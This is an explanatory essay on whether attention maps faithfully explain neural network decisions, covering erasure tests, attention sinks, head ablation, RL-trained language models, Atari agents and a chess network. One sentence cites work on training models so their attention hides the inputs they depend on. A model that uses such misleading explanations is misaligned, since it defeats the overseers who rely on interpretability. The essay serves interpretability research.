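Deleting items in order of attention often took fewer deletions to change the decision than deleting them in random order, but usually took more than following the gradient. In all 16 networks with an encoder, texts where the gradient order needed fewer deletions outnumbered texts where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of those networks, the gradient order needed fewer for more than half of all texts. The gradient has an advantage here because, unlike the attention weight alone, it depends on what an item contains.

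The gradient ranking's advantage came from texts where several items had to be removed to change the decision. Removing only its top-ranked item changed the decision less often than removing attention's top-ranked item in 14 of the 24 networks, including those without an encoder. Serrano and Smith don't treat the gradient ranking as the correct one either.

Many networks also did not change their decision until a large fraction of the items had been removed. In the versions that attend directly to words, this could mean removing hundreds of words, too many for a person to take in as an explanation. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

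### What rescaling does to the result

Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights because deleting an item without rescaling shrinks the weighted sum towards zero, where the network may behave in ways it never did in training. Rescaling has a cost of its own. Suppose item *i* has weight *aᵢ* and value *vᵢ*, and the other items have a weighted average of *m* after rescaling. The original sum is *o = aᵢvᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)m* and the new sum is *m*, so the change is

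*m − o = aᵢ(m − vᵢ)*

The test therefore measures an item's weight multiplied by how much its value differs from the weighted average of the others. If the item's value equals that average, deleting it leaves the sum unchanged, even if it has nearly all the weight. This is why deleting location 1 made no difference in the earlier three-location example.

Rescaling can also exaggerate a location's importance. Location 2 in the same example contributed nothing, but deleting it raises the other weights to 0.875 and 0.125, which raises the sum from 2.0 to 2.5. An agent that fires only above 2.2 would then fire, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the content of location 2 had stopped it from firing before.

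Serrano and Smith's figures therefore show that the decision would usually have been the same if the top sentence's share of the weight had gone to the remaining sentences, not that the top sentence was irrelevant in nine texts out of ten.

### Information from other positions

These classifiers apply attention once or twice. Current language models are transformers, which apply it in each of their many layers. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, several attention heads collect information from other positions and add it to the representation at each position. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for each text.

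After the first layer, a position holds content from other tokens as well as its own. Suppose position B takes 60% of its content from position A in the first layer and keeps 40% of its own. In the second layer, the final position gives B a weight of 0.9 and A a weight of 0.1. Although B gets most of the second layer's attention, A supplies 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 64% of the content. A method called attention rollout multiplies the weights through the layers in this way, but it doesn't account for the size of the values or anything the network does between attention layers.

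Serrano and Smith's comparison of encoders shows that attention was a better guide when each item still held mainly its own word. With an encoder that mixes each word only with its close neighbours, decisions changed after fewer removals than with a recurrent encoder. With no encoder, far fewer removals were enough, and the attention order generally did as well as the gradient order or better.

A 2026 experiment suggests that the content of positions also matters in language models. Dangal and Shakya had gained little by directing extra attention to punctuation and other function words. They also inserted commas at clause boundaries, which reduced the loss of prediction quality at distances of 40 to 80 tokens. They infer that such tokens help more through the information their positions accumulate than through the amount of attention they receive. However, their control inserted ordinary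 words at random positions, so part of the benefit may come from the commas' placement.

### Large weights on small values

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, examined a transformer called BERT. Earlier research had found that many of its heads give large weights to a marker separating two passages, yet changing these weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured what each token adds to a head's output by the length of the weighted vector:

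*contribution of token j = ‖αⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖*

Here *αⱼ* is the attention weight and *f(xⱼ)* is the value vector after the head's output transformation. On 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, the separator's attention weight and the length of its vector *f(xⱼ)* had a rank correlation of −0.69. Its vector tended to be short where its weight was large, so the separator contributed little. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was −0.06.

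BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors, which a map of attention weights alone doesn't show. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's average attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the same approach to a German-to-English translation system. They matched German words to their English translations more accurately using vector lengths than using attention weights. They also found that different layers attend to different words at the same moment. When the system had just taken in the English word "a" and was about to produce "student", the earlier layers focused on "ein" and the later ones on "Schüler", so a map averaged over all layers would blur the two.

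Newer language models show a similar pattern. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token in a text has much shorter value vectors than other tokens, even though it receives a lot of attention. But vector length isn't a complete measure of importance, because two long vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel out.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of attention sinks. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads.

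One common explanation is that a head's weights must sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. The head can then put its weight on a token with a small value vector and add almost nothing to the representation. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this usefully stops information from different positions mixing too much over many layers.

Sinks can distort measurements of attention. Dangal and Shakya measured how attention fades with distance and found that it rose at 100 tokens, where their sampling landed on the start of the text. In the smaller LLaMA model, attention there was about 3.7 times as high as at 5 tokens. They left the 100-token distance out of their analysis.

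Erasure tests can also mislead here. If a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value near zero, deleting it and rescaling the remaining weights multiplies the head's output by about ten. A head that was almost inactive then has a strong effect, so the network may behave very differently even though the sink's content was irrelevant.

Su and colleagues also report sinks in networks that process images, on uninformative background patches, so a bright spot on an empty part of a heatmap doesn't necessarily mean that the network detected something there. Some recent models reduce sinks by adding a gate that can turn down a head's output directly. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism produces all sinks, and mentions reports of architectures with few or none.

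### Heads that make up for a removed head

Researchers can remove a whole attention head instead of a token. If the output hardly changes, the head may have been unimportant, or other parts of the network may have made up for its loss.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and has to complete it with "Mary". Three heads help write the correct name. The intact model scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the other name. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

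Testing heads one at a time in the intact model can miss such backups. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head twice:

*score of a head = effect of removing it after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model*

This score mostly ranked the eight known backups above the other heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its ranking reached 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the result to about 0.40, so it depends on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model is disturbed.

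Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. They changed the strength of an important internal signal gradually, from its normal level (*λ* = 1) through zero to its reverse (*λ* = −1), and measured how much each later component supported the model's answer:

*E(λ) = own + γλ*

The term *own* is the component's baseline contribution, and *γ* is how strongly it responds to the signal. A component with a negative *γ* opposes the signal even in the intact model. When researchers remove the signal, this opposition also disappears, which looks like repair. In four language models, 68 of 81 components responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. Most of the evidence comes from judging whether statements are true or false, but seven heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion task followed the same pattern.

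Both accounts imply that removing a head can understate its effect, but they differ on what a compensating head's attention map means. If the head is dormant, its map reveals little about the current answer, whereas if it is already opposing the signal, its map may highlight words it uses to make the chosen answer less likely.

Compensation also occurs in larger models and when heads are impaired but not removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that after ten heads that retrieve information were removed from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 points of the score it would otherwise have lost, 0.51 of them through changes in other components. The study also found compensation in a Pythia model whose heads remained active but had their weights stored less precisely.

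### From looking at weights to intervening on heads

Because of these problems, much of the research has shifted from attention maps to experiments on attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review from January 2026, describes three main approaches. Researchers can set a head's output to zero, replace it with its average over a dataset, or train the network to work with as few heads as possible.

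The review reports that researchers could remove 70% to 90% of BERT's heads with little loss of performance. Some heads with clear patterns were dispensable, while some that people found hard to interpret were essential. The finding that many heads are redundant is more certain than the exact numbers. For one translation system, the review reports in one place that 17% of the heads preserved 92% of performance, and in another that removing 79% lowered translation quality by at most 0.15 points.

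It also cites evidence that some heads have specific functions. Suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic output by 34% to 51%, much more than suppressing randomly chosen heads did. Removing a head can also improve performance, because some heads push the model's output away from the correct answer.

If removing an attention head changes the model's answer, the head mattered, but the change could come from any of the tokens it attended to, so the experiment doesn't test the head's attention map. To test whether a token with a high attention weight affected the answer, researchers have to block the head's connection to that token or change the token's content.

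*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an easy programming mistake in head ablation. Zeroing part of the attention layer's output after the network has mixed the heads together does not isolate a single head. The study recommends measuring changes in confidence as well as in the chosen token, and comparing the result with those for similar heads on examples not used to select the head.

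*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that researchers can also deliberately make attention misleading by training models to assign little attention to inputs they depend on.

### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine attention in language models trained by reinforcement learning. These models solve problems or answer questions, often after writing out their reasoning, but they are not agents that act in an environment and observe the results. Most of the studies use attention as a training signal or a measurement and do not test whether it explains the output.

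Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *AtManRL*, wanted a model's written reasoning to influence its final answer. After the model has produced a solution, their method works in three steps:

1. It lowers the attention scores of all the reasoning tokens, which weakens their influence on the answer.
2. Over 200 steps of optimisation, it adjusts these reductions to make the original answer probable again.
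3. It calculates a reward intended to reflect how much of the attention to the reasoning the model needed back, and adds this to a reward for a correct answer.

They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and compared it with one rewarded only for correct answers. On school mathematics problems, the average reasoning length fell from 187 to 104 tokens. The share of problems solved at least once in four attempts hardly changed (89.6% against 90.0%). Numbers and symbols made up a larger share of the reasoning, and common function words made up a smaller share.

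This method is sounder than reading the weights directly because it tests how changing attention affects the answer. But Höth and colleagues call such influence necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a token can affect the answer for reasons unrelated to the content of the reasoning. They have not yet tested whether training made the reasoning more faithful, and they worry that the reward may make models less likely to write out the steps where they detect and correct a mistake.

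Two studies train models that reason about images by rewarding attention more directly. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) masks the relevant part of the image to find which words in a response depend on it. It then rewards correct responses in which those words attend to the image more than other words do. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses a form of attention rollout to trace information from the image through the reasoning to the answer, and bases a reward on the resulting map. With either reward, a model could learn to produce larger attention weights without relying more on the image, so the trained model still needs a masking test.

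Ordinary reinforcement learning can also change attention without any such reward. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning increases attention from reasoning tokens to image tokens in the middle and later layers. This shows a change in where the model reads information, but does not show that its answers depend more on the image.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) removes attention heads that emerge during training. With one common form of reinforcement learning, relatively few heads appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated. Stronger heads helped with difficult problems but could cause calculation errors or repetitive loops on easier ones.

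*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention to predict the effect of blocking a region of an image. It records each head's average attention to the region, which gives 1,152 numbers in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. A separate estimator, trained on actual blocking experiments, converts these numbers into a predicted effect. As in the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the attention weights become useful after interventions have established how much each head's attention counts.

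## An Atari agent that sees the screen only through attention

Everything that the Atari agent built by Mott and colleagues at DeepMind learns about the screen passes through one attention layer. Its attention maps are therefore more likely to explain its actions than those of most networks. Mott and colleagues argued that this design makes the maps a more direct guide to the agent's decisions than a heatmap calculated afterwards. They tested the maps in several ways, but not with an attention swap.

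### From the screen to one vector per head

The agent receives a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels. An image-processing network, the vision core, turns the frame into a grid of 27 rows and 20 columns, with 128 numbers at each of the 540 locations. The last stage of the vision core is recurrent, meaning it combines the current frame with its memory of earlier ones, so the grid can also hold information about movement. At each location, the attention layer uses 8 of the numbers as the key and the other 120 as the value.

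A weighted sum discards position. If an enemy's key and value moved to another location, the sum would stay the same. Mott and colleagues therefore append 64 fixed numbers, the spatial basis, to every key and value. Each number depends only on the location's row *i* and column *j*. A typical one is

*cos(πui/h) × cos(πvj/w)*

where *h* and *w* are the height and width of the grid, and *u* and *v* set how quickly the two waves rise and fall. Together the 64 numbers label each location, so the sum can carry information about where something is as well as what it is.

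A small network converts the memory network's previous state into four queries, each with 8 numbers for content and 64 for position. A query with zeros in the position part matches a type of object anywhere on the screen, and a query with zeros in the content part selects whatever is at a particular place. In the driving game Enduro, one attention head scanned the horizon and then tracked approaching cars mostly by content, while another stayed mainly on the road ahead of the player's car.

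Each head applies the softmax to its 540 scores and uses the resulting weights to compute a weighted sum, which is a vector of 184 numbers. The four heads therefore reduce the grid from 69,120 numbers to 736. Another network combines the four vectors with the queries, the agent's previous action and its last reward, and passes the result to the memory network.

### The bottleneck argument

The memory network receives only the weighted sums, not the grid. So if the agent reacts to something on the screen, the information must have come from locations that had some weight. Mott and colleagues add that training should lead the agent to concentrate its weights, because a sum over many locations blurs their contents together.

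The bottleneck guarantees that the information came through the weighted sum, but not that the location with the most weight supplied the part that mattered. Jain and Wallace tested text classifiers with the same kind of bottleneck. The classifiers' final layer received only a weighted sum, yet shuffling the weights left many predictions almost unchanged.

Despite the bottleneck, the agent scored higher overall than a feedforward baseline that had a deeper image-processing network and no attention layer. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the agent's median score over the Atari games was 407.1% and the baseline's was 284.5%. The means were 1,649.0% and 1,479.5%. Scores varied enormously between games. In Seaquest the attention agent scored 546.5% and the baseline 8.5%, but in Chopper Command the attention agent scored 12.3% and the baseline 5,885.2%.

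Two of the paper's reviewers for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019) asked about these failures. One wondered why the agent did not at least match the baseline by spreading its attention evenly. But equal weights would average all 540 locations, and a small object such as a bullet would almost vanish. The other asked whether the maps gave any sign of why the agent played some games badly. Explaining the bad play would have been a demanding test of the maps' usefulness, but the maps in the published paper come from games that the agent plays well.

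*Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025), which proposes a competing design, reports that some attention maps from the agent of Mott and colleagues look random, for example in Atlantis and James Bond. It reports such maps in games where the agent had learned to score more than 10% of human level. The maps were judged by eye, so this finding counts against their plausibility but does not show whether they are faithful, because an agent may well use information from places where a person would not look.

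### Cutting off the small weights

Mott and colleagues wanted to check that the agent was not quietly collecting information from the dark parts of the map. They took the trained agent and set every weight below a fraction *t* of the head's largest weight to zero:

*ãᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ ≥ t × max(a), and 0 otherwise*

They then rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1 and let the agent play. With *t* = 0.1, they compared the average score over 15 runs with the average over 15 normal runs.

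| Game | Score with small weights removed, as a percentage of the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88 ± 11 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89 ± 13 |
| Seaquest | 116 ± 29 |
| Space Invaders | 98 ± 12 |

They conclude that performance does not degrade and that a person can rely on the maps to see what information the agent uses. With so few runs, the claim about performance is a little too strong. The figures are compatible with a true loss of a quarter of the score in Breakout, and the Seaquest result is too uncertain to show much.

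The second part needs more than this test can provide. Suppose the removed locations have a total weight of ε, with an average value of *r*, and the remaining ones have an average value of *k*. The original sum is (1 − ε)*k* + ε*r* and the new sum is *k*, so the change is

*k − [(1 − ε)k + εr] = ε(k − r)*

If the removed locations held 3% of the weight, the sum moves by only 3% of the difference between the two averages. The agent should play normally after such a small change, whatever the bright locations contribute. The test shows that the agent can do without the low-weight locations, but it doesn't test the role of the bright ones.

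It is also unclear how much attention the cutoff removed, because the cutoff is relative to the largest weight. If the brightest location has a weight of 0.1 and the other 539 share the rest equally, each has about 0.0017, and the cutoff deletes 90% of the total. Mott and colleagues found that some heads were sharply peaked and others diffuse, but they do not report what share of the weight they removed. If the share was large in some heads, the result is more impressive than it looks.

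Together with the bottleneck, the test shows that the agent can play roughly as well when all its new visual information comes from locations above the cutoff. The maps therefore give a fair picture of where it reads, but they do not reliably rank the places within the bright area. In the earlier three-location example, the cutoff would be 0.07 and would remove nothing, so the agent would pass the test perfectly even though its map ranks the second and third locations in the wrong order.

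A companion test would remove the attention peaks and keep the rest. Comparing the action probabilities frame by frame would also help, since an agent can make many different moves and still finish with a similar score.

### A fish pasted into Seaquest

In Seaquest the player steers a submarine and shoots at fish. Enemies arrive in regular patterns, so an agent might learn when to fire from the timing alone, while its attention follows the enemies without affecting its actions. To rule this out, Mott and colleagues pasted an extra fish into the image at the start of an episode, entering from the left, which never happens during training. They added the fish only to the pixels the agent received, not to the game itself.

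The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the submarine approached it, fired and turned away. The fish was not part of the game, so the shot could not remove it from the screen, and the submarine turned back and fired again. A NeurIPS reviewer called this part of the paper "extremely convincing".

The fish test is the best evidence in the paper. It intervenes on the input and shows that the agent responds to a fish rather than just replaying a memorised sequence. The bottleneck makes the test more informative than it would be on an ordinary network, because information about the fish could reach the action only through the four weighted sums.

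But an agent with no attention layer might also have fired at the fish, and like any input intervention, the experiment does not isolate the role of attention. The weight on the fish may have caused the shot, or the vision core may have already passed information about the fish to nearby locations that the heads were reading anyway. Researchers could test this by pasting in the fish and setting the attention weights around it to zero. If the submarine still fired, the weight on the fish was not necessary for the shot. The paper also shows only one sequence and does not report how often the agent reacted this way.

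Mott and colleagues did not extend the method to their more ambitious interpretations of the maps. In Space Invaders, two spots of attention, which they call tripwires, follow the player's ship, one on each side, and the ship moves away when a bullet crosses one of them. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, attention runs along the corridors ahead of the player, which they interpret as the agent scanning possible routes. Both interpretations are reasonable hypotheses with clear predictions. For instance, a bullet pasted onto a tripwire should make the ship move, while one pasted just outside it should have no effect.

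### Separate heads for policy and value

Mott and colleagues also compared their maps with blur saliency in Ms. Pac-Man. They let the agent play for more than 200 frames, then made two saliency maps of the last frame, one for the action probabilities and one for the value estimate.

Blurring a spot on the screen changed the policy mostly when the spot was close to Pac-Man, an area that matched one attention head's map. It changed the value estimate when the spot was on the paths further ahead, which matched another head's map. In the baseline agent, the value estimate responded mainly to blurring the score counter. The paper concludes that the second head "contributes directly to the value estimate of the agent".

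The agreement is encouraging because the blurring could have contradicted the attention maps, but Mott and colleagues judged the match by eye from examples and gave no measure of overlap. Two maps can also overlap because both follow the same corridor. Finding out what a head contributes would require removing its sum and recording how much the policy and the value estimate each change.

If the division of labour is real, a bright corridor in the second head's map might help explain why the agent predicts a high return but have little to do with why it turned left. Averaging the four maps into one heatmap would lose this distinction. Mott and colleagues report that the on-screen score often attracts attention, which they attribute to its importance for the value estimate.

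### Information that the current map misplaces or omits

Each grid location corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, but its contents come from a larger area. The two filter layers in the vision core compute each location from 20 by 20 pixels. The recurrent stage then combines each location with its immediate neighbours, which widens the area to 36 by 36 pixels, more than a fifth of the width of the screen. An attention map drawn over the frame can therefore be bright on one object when the useful content came from another beside it.

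Earlier frames widen the area further. At every time step, the recurrent stage also uses its memory of neighbouring locations, so information can move one column per step and cross all 20 columns in 19 steps. Because the agent repeats each action for four frames, this takes little more than a second of play. The trained agent may not move information that far, but the design allows it, and the attention maps would not show it.

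The memory network is another reason the current attention map is incomplete. The agent could attend to a bullet at one moment and dodge it a few steps later, when its attention has moved elsewhere. Its previous action and last reward also reach the memory network without passing through attention. An agent that fires again because its last shot earned a reward might have the same attention map as one that fires because of the enemy in front of it. The network also receives the queries, which carry information from the agent's memory. The bottleneck applies only to new information from the screen, which is one reason to take seriously the concession by Mott and colleagues that the maps may be incomplete.

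### What an attention swap would add

Unlike the fish or the blurring, an attention swap changes only the attention weights, so it would isolate the part of the computation that the map shows.

Two differences suggest that this agent depends on its attention weights more than the text classifiers did. First, its values include the spatial basis, so moving weight to another location changes the sum even if both locations have the same content, whereas the classifiers' hidden states were often nearly interchangeable. Second, its queries depend on its memory, and Vashishth and colleagues found that language networks relied heavily on attention when the scores depended on something besides the item being scored. The experiment could still prove this prediction wrong.

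Randomly shuffling the attention weights would probably make the agent play terribly, because most of the screen in an Atari game is background and the shuffle would move most of the weight from objects to empty space. This would show that the agent needs its attention, but not whether it fired because of the enemy or because of its own ship's position. A more informative test would be to move the weight from one enemy to a similar one on the other side of the screen, one attention head at a time, and check whether the agent's preference between left and right reversed.

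An adversarial search like Jain and Wallace's could change the attention weights in many ways without changing the output, because each head has 540 weights to vary and only 184 output numbers to keep fixed. But weights cannot be negative, which limits the search when nearly all of them start at zero. Wiegreffe and Pinter prefer an alternative that, for games, would mean training a second agent to match the first one's action probabilities while attending to different places.

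A robot study, *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026), separates three edits that a swap experiment on a game-playing agent could borrow:

- Remove an item's weight and rescale the others.
- Keep the weights and set the item's value to zero.
- Keep the weights and replace the value with one from a different observation, scaled to the same length.

The first two test whether the policy needs to read the item, and the third tests whether misleading content there does harm. In the study, when the same unedited policy was run twice, one run succeeded and the other failed in 7% to 11% of episodes, so this kind of experiment needs a baseline for chance variation.

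Nobody appears to have published a test that replaces a trained reinforcement learning agent's attention weights with shuffled, uniform or adversarially chosen ones. Several studies address related questions. *Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets* (2026) compares learned attention with uniform attention, but it trains the uniform version from the start. That version learned more slowly, which shows that attention helps learning, but not what a trained agent relies on.

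Mott and colleagues ran a similar comparison on seven games. They trained one agent with fixed queries and another that weights each location by the size of its key. Their median scores were 274.7% and 274.5%, respectively, compared with 541.1% for the full design. The full design did clearly better in five games and about the same in Enduro, but in Seaquest it reached only 28.2% while the agent with fixed queries reached 1,435.9%. Queries that depend on memory usually improve scores, but this result also concerns how well agents learn.

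*Reward-Conditioned Attention* explicitly sets aside the debate about faithfulness and asks only how rewards shape attention. Its agent attended more to other road users as the risk of a collision rose, with an average rank correlation of 0.29 within episodes. This links attention to the situation, but not to the steering or braking that followed. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, did compare attention with behaviour, using a driving planner trained by imitation. They removed each object in turn from over 80,000 scenes and found that attention was a correlational guide, not a causal one.

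### Inverting the mask of a trained Atari agent

*Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest thing to a swap on an Atari agent. The agent has one attention mask for the policy and another for the value estimate. Each mask multiplies the features at every location by a number between 0 and 1. Unlike in the attention layer of Mott and colleagues, these numbers do not have to sum to 1, and the network keeps the grid of features instead of adding it up.

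After training, they replaced the policy mask *M* with its opposite, 1 − *M*, and let the agent play 100 episodes of each game. The table gives mean scores for the version with only a policy mask.

| Game | Normal mask | Inverted mask | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 595.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,833.8 | 268.9 | 247.8 |
| Space Invaders | 19,102.8 | 306.9 | 142.1 |
| Beamrider | 28,495.3 | 1,554.2 | 356.5 |
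| Fishing Derby | 37.5 | −75.7 | −93.1 |
| Seaquest | 2,784.0 | 158.2 | 82.8 |

The mean score fell by 94% or more in every game except Fishing Derby, where scores can be negative. The trained agent clearly depends on its mask. This result is stronger than the cutoff test's because inverting the mask suppresses the bright regions.

Inverting the mask also amplifies everything else. If a mask is close to 0 over the background, its inverse is close to 1 there, so later layers receive many features that the network had learned to suppress. The collapse may therefore come from losing the attended objects, from the added background features, or from both. Itaya and colleagues did not try a shuffled mask or a uniform one with the same average, either of which would help to separate these causes. A mask that dimmed the bright regions and left the background unchanged would be even better.

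The agent does not need the mask to play these games. Without attention, the same agent averaged 662.0 in Breakout, higher than the version with a policy mask. Vashishth and colleagues found a similar result for film reviews.

They also repeated the fish experiment, adding a fish to the image just after the agent had destroyed one. Both masks highlighted the new fish, and the agent attacked it. They then pasted a full oxygen gauge over a low one while the submarine was rising for air. The policy mask stopped highlighting the gauge at once, but the submarine kept rising for two of the pictured frames before it dived. Itaya and colleagues say that the policy mask shows what contributes to behaviour in the current state. The delay fits that claim poorly and suggests that the agent was still acting on information in its memory.

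### One attention weight in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested individual attention peaks in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. This version learned by supervised training on games in which an earlier network guided a search, so its connection to reinforcement learning is indirect.

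The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. They suspected that the network chooses its move partly by considering the move it would make after the opponent's reply. One attention head in a late layer often gave a large weight to the link between the destinations of these two moves. This link had the highest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8% of puzzles.

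Jenner and colleagues set that one weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. A fall of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

This test of the peak, which the Atari study lacks, favoured attention. However, it does not justify treating the attention map alone as an explanation. In most puzzles the effect was smaller than 1.5. The researchers had also chosen the head for its unusually large effect on the output, and they used each puzzle's known solution to decide which weights to remove.

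Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the experiment on 8,648 puzzles that the same network gets wrong. In each, the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In 61.6% of these puzzles, removing the weight that links the two moves still had a larger effect than removing all the other weights in the head. In one puzzle, removing it cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

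So the weight supported a move the network did not play. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention layer, but later processing replaced it, usually with a quieter and safer move. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's internal signals to put less emphasis on the opponent's threats, it found the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone looking at the unaltered network's attention map would see part of the calculation behind a winning attack and could easily mistake it for the reason the network chose the quiet move.

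## Atari and racing agents: does the attention map point at the right pixels?

The chess network has one token for each square, so researchers know where on the board to draw an attention weight. Agents that play from a screen usually compute attention over a coarse grid of features, so researchers have to convert grid locations back into pixels. The common conversion method can place a bright spot well away from the object the network responded to.

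### How stretching a map moves it

Most of these agents process the screen with convolutional layers. Each layer slides a small window, called the kernel, over its input and computes new features at each position. The stride is the distance between one position and the next. When the stride is smaller than the kernel, neighbouring windows overlap.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives the kernels and strides of a standard Atari network, which takes 84-by-84-pixel frames. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this network as its Atari example. The table follows one row of the grid through the three layers.

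| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Locations in a row | Screen pixels behind each location | Pixels between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 | 8 |

A location's receptive field is the set of pixels that can influence it. In the final 7 by 7 grid, each location's receptive field is 43% as wide as the screen. An object in the middle of the screen can lie in the receptive fields of 25 of the 49 locations.

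If an attention layer operates on this grid and a researcher stretches its map to fit the screen, each location fills a square 12 pixels wide. The leftmost column depends on pixels 0 to 35, but the heatmap shows it over pixels 0 to 11, so its centre appears 12 pixels too far left. The middle column is correctly placed, and the rightmost column appears 12 pixels too far right. Stretching therefore shifts bright spots away from the centre of the screen by up to a seventh of the screen's width.

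The error for a particular object can be larger, because the object may be anywhere in the receptive field. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi give a formula for it:

*D = mS(1 − c) + l(1 − cS/L)*, where *c = 1 / (1 + (S − L)/W)*

Here *W* is the width of the image, *L* the kernel, *S* the stride, *m* the column number (starting from 0) and *l* the object's distance from the left edge of the window. *D* is how far the object lies to the right of the place where the heatmap shows it. The three layers of the Atari network together act like one layer with a kernel of 36 and a stride of 8, so *c* is 1.5 and the formula becomes

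*D = ⅔l − 4m*

In the leftmost column, *D* ranges from 0 to 24 pixels. Even in the middle column, the object can be 12 pixels to either side of its place on the map.

### Drawing the receptive fields

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) avoid the outward shift by drawing the whole receptive field of every location. They added an attention layer after the standard network's convolutional layers. The layer computes a positive number for each grid location and multiplies the features there by that number. These numbers do not have to sum to 1, so they form a mask like the one in Itaya and colleagues' agent. Forcing them to sum to 1 lowered the score in five of six games.

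The brightness of a pixel *p* on their heatmap is the sum of the mask values of all the locations that depend on it:

*brightness(p) = Σ aᵢ, over every location i whose receptive field contains p*

This brightens the right area but spreads the brightness widely, and it favours the middle of the screen. With the 7 by 7 grid, a central pixel can belong to 25 receptive fields and a corner pixel to only one, so a uniform mask would look 25 times brighter in the centre than in the corners.

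To get sharper attention maps, Nikulin and colleagues built a second version, called Dense, with small receptive fields and strides in its last convolutional layer. They call the version based on the standard network Sparse. To fit Dense into memory, they had to sum the features over all locations after the attention layer, which discards position, so they also trained a Sparse network with the same summing. The table shows mean scores.

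| Game | No attention | Sparse | Sparse with summing | Dense with summing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

Dense scored lower than Sparse in every game, which suggests a trade-off between clear maps and good play. But in four of the six games, Dense did slightly better than Sparse with summing. Much of the loss may therefore come from the summing rather than the smaller receptive fields. Nikulin and colleagues mention that it might help to add position labels before the sum, as Mott and colleagues did, but they did not try it.

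Small receptive fields do not guarantee a readable attention map either. Moving the attention layer to just after the first convolutional layer hardly changed the scores but made the maps less coherent.

Even a correctly placed map shows only how much the mask scaled each location. In the Sparse version, the next layer has separate weights for every location, so it can undo the scaling. Suppose two locations hold equal features, and the mask multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0.2. If the next layer then multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 10, the second contributes twice as much as the first, even though it looks dimmer on the map.

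Nikulin and colleagues interpret several of their attention maps as showing strategies. In Breakout, the Dense agent's attention moves to the end of a tunnel through the bricks as soon as the tunnel is complete. In Seaquest, attention gathers around the oxygen bar as oxygen runs low, and the submarine rises. In another sequence, attention moves to the bottom left corner when a few pixels of a target appear there, and the agent then turns and shoots. The timing in the Seaquest examples makes the interpretations credible, but Nikulin and colleagues did not test them by moving or removing any of these objects.

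### Convolutions without overlap

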